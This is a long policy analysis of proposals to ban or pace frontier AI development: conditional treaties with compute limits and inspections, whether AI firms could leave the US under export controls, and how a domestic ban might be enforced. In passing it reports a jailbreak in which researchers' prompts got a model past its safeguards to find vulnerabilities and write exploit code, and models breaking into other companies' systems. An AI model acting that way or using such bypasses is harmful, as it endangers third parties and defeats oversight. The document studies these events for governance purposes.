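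Critics don't expect reassurance to work on Beijing. NIPP (2026), a national-security think tank, says China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to escape the obligations. Leahy and Alfour call a data-centre ban by one country a "leap of faith". Supporters can reply that a temporary halt limits the risk, and that a law with prison sentences is harder to dismiss than a speech. Countries have given up weapons unilaterally before, with mixed results.

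But a halt can reassure others only if they can see it. Satellites can show that construction of data centres has stopped, but not what the finished ones are computing. A moratorium on construction would therefore be a clearer signal to China than a ban on superintelligence that left every data centre running. Yet ControlAI thinks a country should never adopt the moratorium, unlike the ban, on its own.

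### How much danger each argument assumes

A country that bans frontier AI development to protect itself from a takeover by its own systems accepts a rival's lead, so the ban makes sense only if the country thinks the danger is high. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But in Katzke and Futerman's example, a 10% risk was not enough to make stopping the better choice. Protecting against ordinary accidents makes sense at a much lower estimate of the danger, though it may justify only strict containment rules rather than a ban.

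The claim that a leader's halt slows its followers is about how knowledge spreads, so it could be true even if AI were harmless. The delay would then be a pure loss, since medicines and other benefits would arrive later. Likewise, stopping first could make an offer more believable however dangerous AI is, but a government would make the offer only if it wanted everyone to slow down.

The argument that a country can accept coming second in AI is most convincing to people who expect AI to be less powerful. If AI spreads gradually like other technologies, coming second is bearable, but there is also less reason for a ban. Someone who expects superintelligence to overpower governments can't easily call a rival's lead harmless, unless they also believe the rival would lose control of its superintelligence. If they are right, no country would gain by building it first, but a Chinese superintelligence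 would be as dangerous to Americans as one built at home.

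## The case for a ban that takes effect only when others join

Most people who campaign for a pause want the United States to stop only if China stops too. In statements collected in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten dialogue, PauseAI insists that China sign the treaty, and Yudkowsky asks for enough major powers to declare that they are willing to stop. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of pause protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. He focuses on America because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down.

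The supporter in Alexander's dialogue wants the two governments to build the means of pausing now. They would agree on a red line that triggers the pause and on "green lines", the methods of controlling AI they would need to see before resuming development. People could keep using existing AI during the pause. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI want a similar rule for data centres and other precursors of superintelligence that would take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined.

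A conditional ban is meant to keep a country from holding back alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the worst score. It can do that only if each country can tell whether the other has stopped, so most of the difficulty is in the inspections.

### The trigger

Congress could pass a ban now but delay its effect until other countries accept the same limit on development. The law would set the limit, list the countries that must accept it, and name the person or body who decides whether they have. Both of the Sanders bills would instead apply at home without waiting for other countries.

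Who decides whether other countries have joined affects how believable the offer is. If the president had to certify that China had accepted the limit, a president who disliked the ban could refuse, and Beijing would know that. An automatic start would be more convincing, but a false Chinese declaration could then bind the United States. As a compromise, ratification could start inspections automatically, and the limits could take effect once inspectors had checked each country's declarations.

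### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty of 15 articles, which shows what countries might be asked to accept. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day.

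The draft limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may proceed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The main limit on training compute is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, and lower than the 3×10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The institute's researchers set it low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year. To slow those gains, they would also restrict research into better training methods and chips.

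Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 training operations by mid-2025. Under the treaty, their owners could keep running them but could not train them much further. This limit reduces the incentive to rush out a huge model just before the treaty starts, though a developer could still use any model it finished in time.

**Declaring chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

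**Inspection.** Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work operators report. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. For training runs in the middle band, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so each country's inspector could block runs in the other country.

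Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. The draft treaty relies on national intelligence services, whistleblowers (who would get asylum), and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty between countries that don't trust each other, although a veto would itself be a warning sign.

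The institute's researchers think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They estimate that a hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days, but would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger. A cheater could therefore break the rule fairly easily, but would have trouble secretly building a model much bigger than existing ones unless training methods improved.

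**Penalties.** The council could order extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. Under the draft, members promise not to retaliate against proportionate attacks of this kind. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after a strike on its own data centres. If one of them cheated, the more realistic penalty would be for the other to resume development.

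A country could withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that had decided to race would probably refuse. The researchers acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One stronger option they mention is letting each side install switches that can permanently disable the other's chips.

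The draft counts several deadlines from its "entry into force", but no article specifies when that happens. A conditional ban depends on such a clause, so governments or national legislatures would have to write it. The paper outlines a gradual path to the treaty. The two countries would start with joint declarations, such as a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, before negotiating limits.

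### Calls for "pacing" in 2026

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for some of this groundwork. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July with 1,224 signatures. The number soon reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and a count by company. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

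The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it contains no limit, trigger or list of countries. thezvi thinks this vagueness was right, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is and when to act could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter plays down the danger. He objects that the phrase "security measures" makes the problem sound manageable by normal means, when he thinks no such measures would hold a superintelligence.

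In June, Anthropic proposed that developers build a way to slow down or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The company's commitment, quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, is that if there were a way to verify a pause, it "expects" that it would slow or stop when other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic did not say which developers it meant, how much they would have to slow down, or who would check. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also found the plan short on specifics, though Anthropic offered the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

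OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also said that OpenAI would hold back its own scaling "as needed", but did not say what would count as need or what the standards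 should be.

Voluntary promises have a poor record. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no company stopped, and Lawfare attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. A private deal between competitors might also break antitrust law, as one of the OpenAI signatories pointed out. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state legislators nevertheless urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They presented this as an addition to government action. A conditional ban would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

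The Center for American Progress addressed its proposals to the two governments before their September talks. It suggested five things:

1. an emergency line for AI safety problems
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing
3. a working group with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public
5. a statement by both presidents

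By November, the governments had agreed on a channel for warnings. The definition would be the most valuable of the five for a conditional ban because it could become a trigger. But the think tank left negotiators to decide what the definition would say, and it did not propose a limit on development or an inspection system.

### Holdouts

If a ban takes effect only when other countries join, those countries can block it. Suppose a law listed ten countries and each had a 90% chance of joining, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten would join would be only about 35%. In practice, many countries would follow the United States and China, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. Even so, a long list gives the last country to join a lot of bargaining power.

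The simplest trigger would require only a few countries to join. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures and signed the employees' letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that those two must lead, but warn that if nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A two-country trigger would therefore need a plan for bringing in the other countries.

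The law could also base its trigger on shares of computing power instead of the number of countries, much as the 1987 ozone agreement used shares of world consumption. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about 75% of computing power and China about 15%. A trigger of 87% would therefore require both countries but no others, so no other country would have a veto.

China would still have a reason to stay out, though penalties might help. Under the institute's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and Leahy and Alfour also suggest sanctions and tariffs. This would put heavy pressure on a country that imports all its chips, but less on China, which makes some of its own. Alexander's supporter expects China to be interested anyway, because a country that is losing a race gains more from stopping it.

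If China refused to join, a conditional ban would leave American companies free to continue as they do now. That is its main advantage for people who worry mostly about rivalry, and its main weakness for people who worry mostly about one of those companies losing control of its own system.

A government could also offer a conditional ban insincerely, expecting the other side to refuse. But if the law had a clear trigger, China could easily test the offer by passing a matching law and seeing whether the American ban took effect.

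### What happens while everyone waits

The institute's researchers give several reasons not to delay a halt. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for two years, a run of 10^24 operations would do what a run of 9×10^24 does today. To keep the draft equally strict, negotiators would have to lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to about two. There would also be more chips to find, and perhaps secret government facilities that do not exist yet.

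Waiting also makes a ban on training less useful, because once developers have trained a system that is dangerous to run, governments have to control how people use it as well. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now. By June 2026, Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, according to Scientific American. If a treaty started now, inspectors would need to know whether a data centre full of permitted models was answering customers' questions or designing better AI, and the draft has no well-developed way to find out.

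The usual reply is that governments should use the waiting time to prepare. They could locate chips, train inspectors and fund research into chips that can securely report how people are using them. Such chips might take two to five years to develop. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar case for measures that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed for monitoring automated AI research. He compares them to some of the pedals and sensors that a driver needs to slow down in an emergency. None of this work requires anyone to stop AI development first, and much of it would also help to enforce a purely national ban.

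Supporters also expect political opinion to change quickly after a serious accident, and want a text ready when it does. The summer of 2026 offers some evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their models broke into other companies' systems, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. The incidents helped bring about talks between governments, but no government adopted a limit on training. Governments may adopt one only after a worse accident, when the system that caused it would already exist.

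Some versions of the proposal wait for a danger sign as well as for other countries. For Anthropic, the sign is AI that improves itself too quickly, and for Alexander's supporter it is the red line. This makes the offer easier to accept, because nobody gives up anything until the danger is plain. But researchers can't reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so they might recognise the red line only after crossing it. A ban that waited only for other countries would avoid that problem, but governments would have to stop before they had proof that they needed to.

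## Whether AI firms could leave

If the United States banned frontier AI development on its own, its developers would have a reason to continue abroad, and Leicht expects the industry to regroup there eventually. However, in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 post on the blog of the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argued that the government could easily use existing laws to stop a leading developer from leaving, and probably would.

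### What a firm would have to move

Woodruff considers an AI company that wants to escape American control altogether. Moving its head office to Paris would not be enough if it rented data centres from Amazon or Microsoft, because the US government could still give those firms orders. The company would have to move or replace nearly everything it uses.

| What must move | How the government could stop it | Where that power is weak |
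|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse an export licence | Chips that are already abroad |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Require a licence, or block the transfer in an emergency | A copy is easy to carry, and its legal status is unsettled |
| Staff | Restrict the technology they may share | People can leave, and they remember how to do the work |
| Money | Freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners | Private savings and foreign investors |
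| Contracts | Forbid American cloud companies, banks and suppliers to deal with the firm | Foreign suppliers that can do without American business |

The main tool for controlling what AI firms take abroad is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which the US Commerce Department decides which civilian goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. A company that ships its own controlled chips to its own building abroad is exporting them, even without a sale.

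Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the deemed-export rule also covers transfers inside the United States. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

The department can act against one company at a time by sending an "is-informed" letter, privately telling the company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

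To restrict the flow of money, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block any transaction in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company could hardly move abroad without such transactions, since it would at least have to rent premises and open bank accounts. The president can use either law without a new vote in Congress, and people who break either can go to prison.

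Model weights are harder to keep in the country. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each a copy would fit on a single portable drive. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. The Commerce Department could still try to restrict the export of a particular company's weights by sending it a letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export-control law, because they are the actual technology. IEEPA is a less certain basis, since Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a company could argue that weights qualify.

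### Smuggling and starting again

Woodruff thinks a company could not leave secretly because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. He compares the likely uproar to what would follow if Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada.

A frontier AI company could not smuggle its chips out of the country. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Moving even one million in weekly shipments of 2,000 would take more than nine years, and most of the chips would be obsolete before the last ones arrived. The chips are also concentrated in data centres, where officials could easily watch them.

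A small group in another country could use smuggled chips to exceed the Sanders-Casar bill's limit of 10^25 operations. Five shipments would bring enough H100s to do so in about a month. The group would still be far behind the frontier, since a company with a million H100s could do the same training run in about seven hours.

A company might instead abandon its chips and start again. Woodruff thinks it would lose its competitive position if it did. To buy new chips, it would need manufacturers willing to risk losing the American equipment and software they depend on. It would lose American investors, and every bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to refuse it. If it took its model weights illegally, outsiders would probably notice a highly capable model that had appeared without a large training run. If it left the weights behind, its staff would have only what they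 remembered, which he thinks is too little to compete with the remaining American companies.

Woodruff asks whether a company could leave the United States and stay at the frontier. That is the right question if the government has only made it harder for AI companies to operate, but a ban would also stop the American companies that remained. A company that left could then spend several years rebuilding without any American rival pulling further ahead. It would still have Chinese rivals, but it would only have to resume the work to defeat the purpose of the ban.

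### Who would give the order

Woodruff infers that the government would try to stop an AI company from leaving because it values the American lead so highly. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and Congress has restricted chip sales with votes from both parties. The Trump administration has been more lenient about selling chips to foreign buyers, but Woodruff thinks it would treat a departing company differently. Chip sales earn money for American firms and the government can stop them later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. Blocking a departure would also be much easier than nationalising the company, which the president could not do without Congress.

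A ban complicates this reasoning, because a government that orders its companies to stop is no longer trying to extend their lead. It would have a different reason to keep them at home, since the ban might otherwise only move the work abroad. But the officials in charge of export controls might not share that motive. If Congress passed a ban over a president's veto, the same president would decide whether to refuse licences or declare an emergency, because the law allows these steps but doesn't require them. To guard against inaction, the ban's sponsors would have to make the controls mandatory, as Sanders's data-centre moratorium does for some chip exports.

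### The Fable and Mythos order

In June 2026 the government used export controls against a frontier developer's models for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

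David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave either model to any foreign person without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)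 that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. As Rozenshtein points out, it could have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that such an order locks most of a laboratory's engineers out of its best models, but this overstates the effect because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

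Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models available. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and on 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request.

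On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, lend staff to government testers and provide computing power for official research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

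In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models.

The episode is good evidence that the government can act fast enough to interrupt a departure. A letter from one department affected Anthropic's products, customers and staff within hours, and the company obeyed. But Anthropic was not trying to leave. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and it needed to settle the dispute and get its models back on sale. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of going to court. A company that had lost its main business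 to a permanent ban would have less to gain by cooperating.

### Whether the courts would agree

No judge ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June because it had lost access to Fable 5. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once the model was back.

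The government might well have lost. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released any technology to them.

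The government could answer that a rival can use a model's replies to copy much of what it can do, a technique called distillation. But the regulations exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it, so the possibility of copying may not be enough to trigger the rule. Members of Congress also asked, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires.

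Most of these objections would not help a company that wanted to leave. They concern customers who use a model remotely, whereas a departing company would send chips and weights out of the country, which is much closer to an ordinary export. The destination would be the government's difficulty, because one of the two rules Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, and would be a strange basis for stopping a move to London or Toronto. The other rule, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, looks more useful.

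A company could also challenge the emergency powers in court. A court has already ruled against President Trump's tariffs, though Woodruff thinks that case is different because tariffs are taxes, while blocking a company's move would be an outright restriction. The company would have to stay during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended the order. Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by writing the necessary powers into the ban.

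### Whether allies would help

Foreign suppliers quickly took advantage of the June shutdown. The next day, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as available regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the American order. But Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready, because no one can train a competitive model in a day. The order made the model easier to market and perhaps won Z.ai more customers, but it did not move any American research abroad.

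The effect on governments could last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski report a warning from the French president that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare this with satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same kind of duplication in frontier AI.

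Woodruff thinks the United States could make allies turn away an AI company that tried to leave. It has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls on China, and it threatened sanctions to make the EU comply with its policy on Iran. It could also limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting the company off from American services. But a government might resist harder to keep a frontier AI developer than it did to keep trading with Iran, particularly if it had just lost access to American models. An ally would also find it easier to refuse to extradite people than to import a million unlicensed chips.

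### Offices in London, data centres in the Gulf

Britain has already tried to attract Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 5 April Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials had drawn up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there. The prime minister's office supported the proposals, and officials intended to present them to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May.

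Later in April, Anthropic announced a London office with room for 800 people, about four times its staff there. A researcher at the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi that this might be a political signal to the Trump administration, but that it could well have happened within a few years anyway. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi) also mentions the city's other attractions, including low corporation tax and a cluster of AI offices. Britain can evidently attract researchers more easily than computing power. OpenAI was expanding its British workforce at the same time, but it had just abandoned a large data-centre project in north-east England because of energy costs and uncertainty about copyright law.

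None of the British proposals would have taken Anthropic out of American jurisdiction. But a large foreign office would make it easier for a company to leave gradually, because it could transfer people there before a ban took effect. If the company obeyed the ban instead, several hundred experienced staff would be in London, where a new employer could hire them.

Data centres abroad are a more direct problem for Woodruff's argument, because developers could use them without smuggling chips. He notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the developers' main sources of computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. But American companies are also building in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. At 14,000 H100s per 20 megawatts, that is enough power for about 700,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations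 in about ten hours. A developer with full use of such a site could train a frontier model without shipping any chips from America.

The US government would still have a lot of influence over the site. It could forbid American companies to train frontier models anywhere in the world, and the Gulf operators would need American suppliers for new chips and support. If the host government took over the buildings, it could keep using the chips already there, but they would gradually become outdated. How much a host could gain this way depends on how much computing power American companies have put abroad by the time a ban begins. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but it is no longer in force.

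Companies have exaggerated their readiness to leave before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to go. Leaving would only have meant withdrawing a product from a market, which is much easier than moving a laboratory. Woodruff concludes that American developers can't credibly use the threat of leaving the United States to fend off regulation.

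### An industry that regrows elsewhere

All these powers are strongest against a company that tries to take its property abroad. They do much less to stop a new industry from growing there with money from other investors and researchers who resign. Woodruff accepts that the measures he describes probably wouldn't keep individuals from leaving.

On a small scale, AI researchers are already leaving US-owned companies to start their own in Europe. Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence in Paris. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, some of it from American investors such as Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In London, the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver launched Ineffable Intelligence, which had seven cofounders by September;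 Kahn (2026) describes its latest hires. The US government didn't try to stop either researcher, and it is hard to see on what grounds it could have.

Both companies are tiny compared with the American industry. Fortune (2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, so LeCun's billion is less than 0.4% of that year's total. Neither company is a clear case of frontier work moving out of America, because LeCun is building something other than a language model and Silver's previous employer already had its headquarters in London.

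A foreign AI industry may not need emigrants from American companies. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, and how long they had stayed made little difference. Preventing American firms from moving abroad would not have affected most of these researchers.

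So far, the United States has had more trouble attracting new AI researchers than keeping the ones it has. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), though more still arrive than leave. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar pattern among leading researchers of Chinese origin. Those already in the United States mostly stay, but a growing share of talented people seem to be staying in China from the start.

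These figures come from a period when the United States had most of the best jobs in frontier AI. A ban would eliminate many of those jobs, so emigration would probably rise, especially among foreign staff with somewhere to return to. Stricter deemed-export rules, which would protect technical secrets by keeping foreign researchers away from the most advanced work, could increase emigration further. Rozenshtein warns that they would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign talent in the long run.

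The US government could still restrict what some of the people who left do abroad. Since October 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before helping factories in China make advanced chips, and Congress could apply a similar rule to frontier AI. That would deter citizens and permanent residents who hoped to return, but it would not bind an Indian or Canadian researcher who had gone home for good.

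A new laboratory staffed by such people would start without the weights of American models, and its founders would need investors willing to forgo business in the United States. But the founders would know which methods had worked, so they could avoid much expensive trial and error. A rich state could supply the money and electricity. Chips would be harder to get, and how quickly the laboratory caught up would depend largely on how many it could buy.

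## Whether a ban could be enforced at home

A ban would also have to stop the companies and researchers who stay in the country. To enforce it, the government would need a clear definition of what the law forbids, a way to detect violations, evidence that convinces a court, and penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking the law.

### Defining superintelligence

The first outline from Sanders and Casar covers systems that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which, taken literally, may include products already on sale. Existing models write software, translate, draft contracts and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people, and that is arguably a broad range. A prosecutor applying this test could also cite what OpenAI said about its Astra model, which it released on the day the two politicians announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban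 on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gave a different test, whether a system would "surpass human intelligence". The bill sets a higher bar, beating people in most domains or tasks. That probably leaves out today's models, but an inspector would still have to decide which humans to compare them with. A model can answer more tax law questions correctly than almost any adult and still give worse advice than a good tax lawyer. Somebody would also have to list the domains. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so even the order of the top models depends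 on the tasks testers choose.

S. 2938, the Senate bill on federal testing, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a superintelligence must also be able to work autonomously for long periods and potentially modify itself to get around human control. This would exclude a system that only answers questions, however clever it was. But autonomy and self-modification are hard to test for too.

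Vague wording is a bigger problem in a criminal law than in ordinary regulation, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids. The new department could publish a test with set tasks and pass marks. Developers would then know what was forbidden, but they could also train a model to score just below the pass marks.

### Counting operations instead

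A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments, since an inspector can check the number of operations against a developer's records.

Any fixed compute limit goes out of date. The EU puts its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26. As of May 2026, only three models with published estimates exceeded 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Those models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all date from 2025 and have since been overtaken. Developers rarely publish the figure, so the true number is probably higher. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, so a limit set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

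Legislators also have to decide which compute counts towards the total when a model is distilled, meaning trained to imitate an existing model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. If the law counts only the compute used to train the distilled model, a developer can make a strong model while staying far below the limit. New York's legislators considered a special rule for distilled models but dropped it.

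The EU lets its AI Office designate a model as dangerous even if it falls below the threshold. An American ban could do the same for future training, though prosecutors could hardly punish a developer for a run that was legal at the time.

### How large an illegal site would have to be

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^27 operations. That is twice as many as xAI used for Grok 4, whose training run is the largest known, according to Epoch AI. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed completes about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days, so the company needs about 289,000 chips to finish in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw about 400 megawatts, half as much as the city of San Diego.

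But the H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia now makes a much faster chip, Rubin, and plans for 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt data centre. A Rubin chip performs 4×10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5×10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Developers have learned to train with less precise numbers, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, so 8 bits are often enough.

| Chip and precision | Chips needed for 10^27 operations in 100 days | Power | Time at a 20-megawatt site |
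|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 289,000 | 405 MW | 5.5 years |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 72,000 | 181 MW | 2.5 years |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 16,500 | 41 MW | 207 days |

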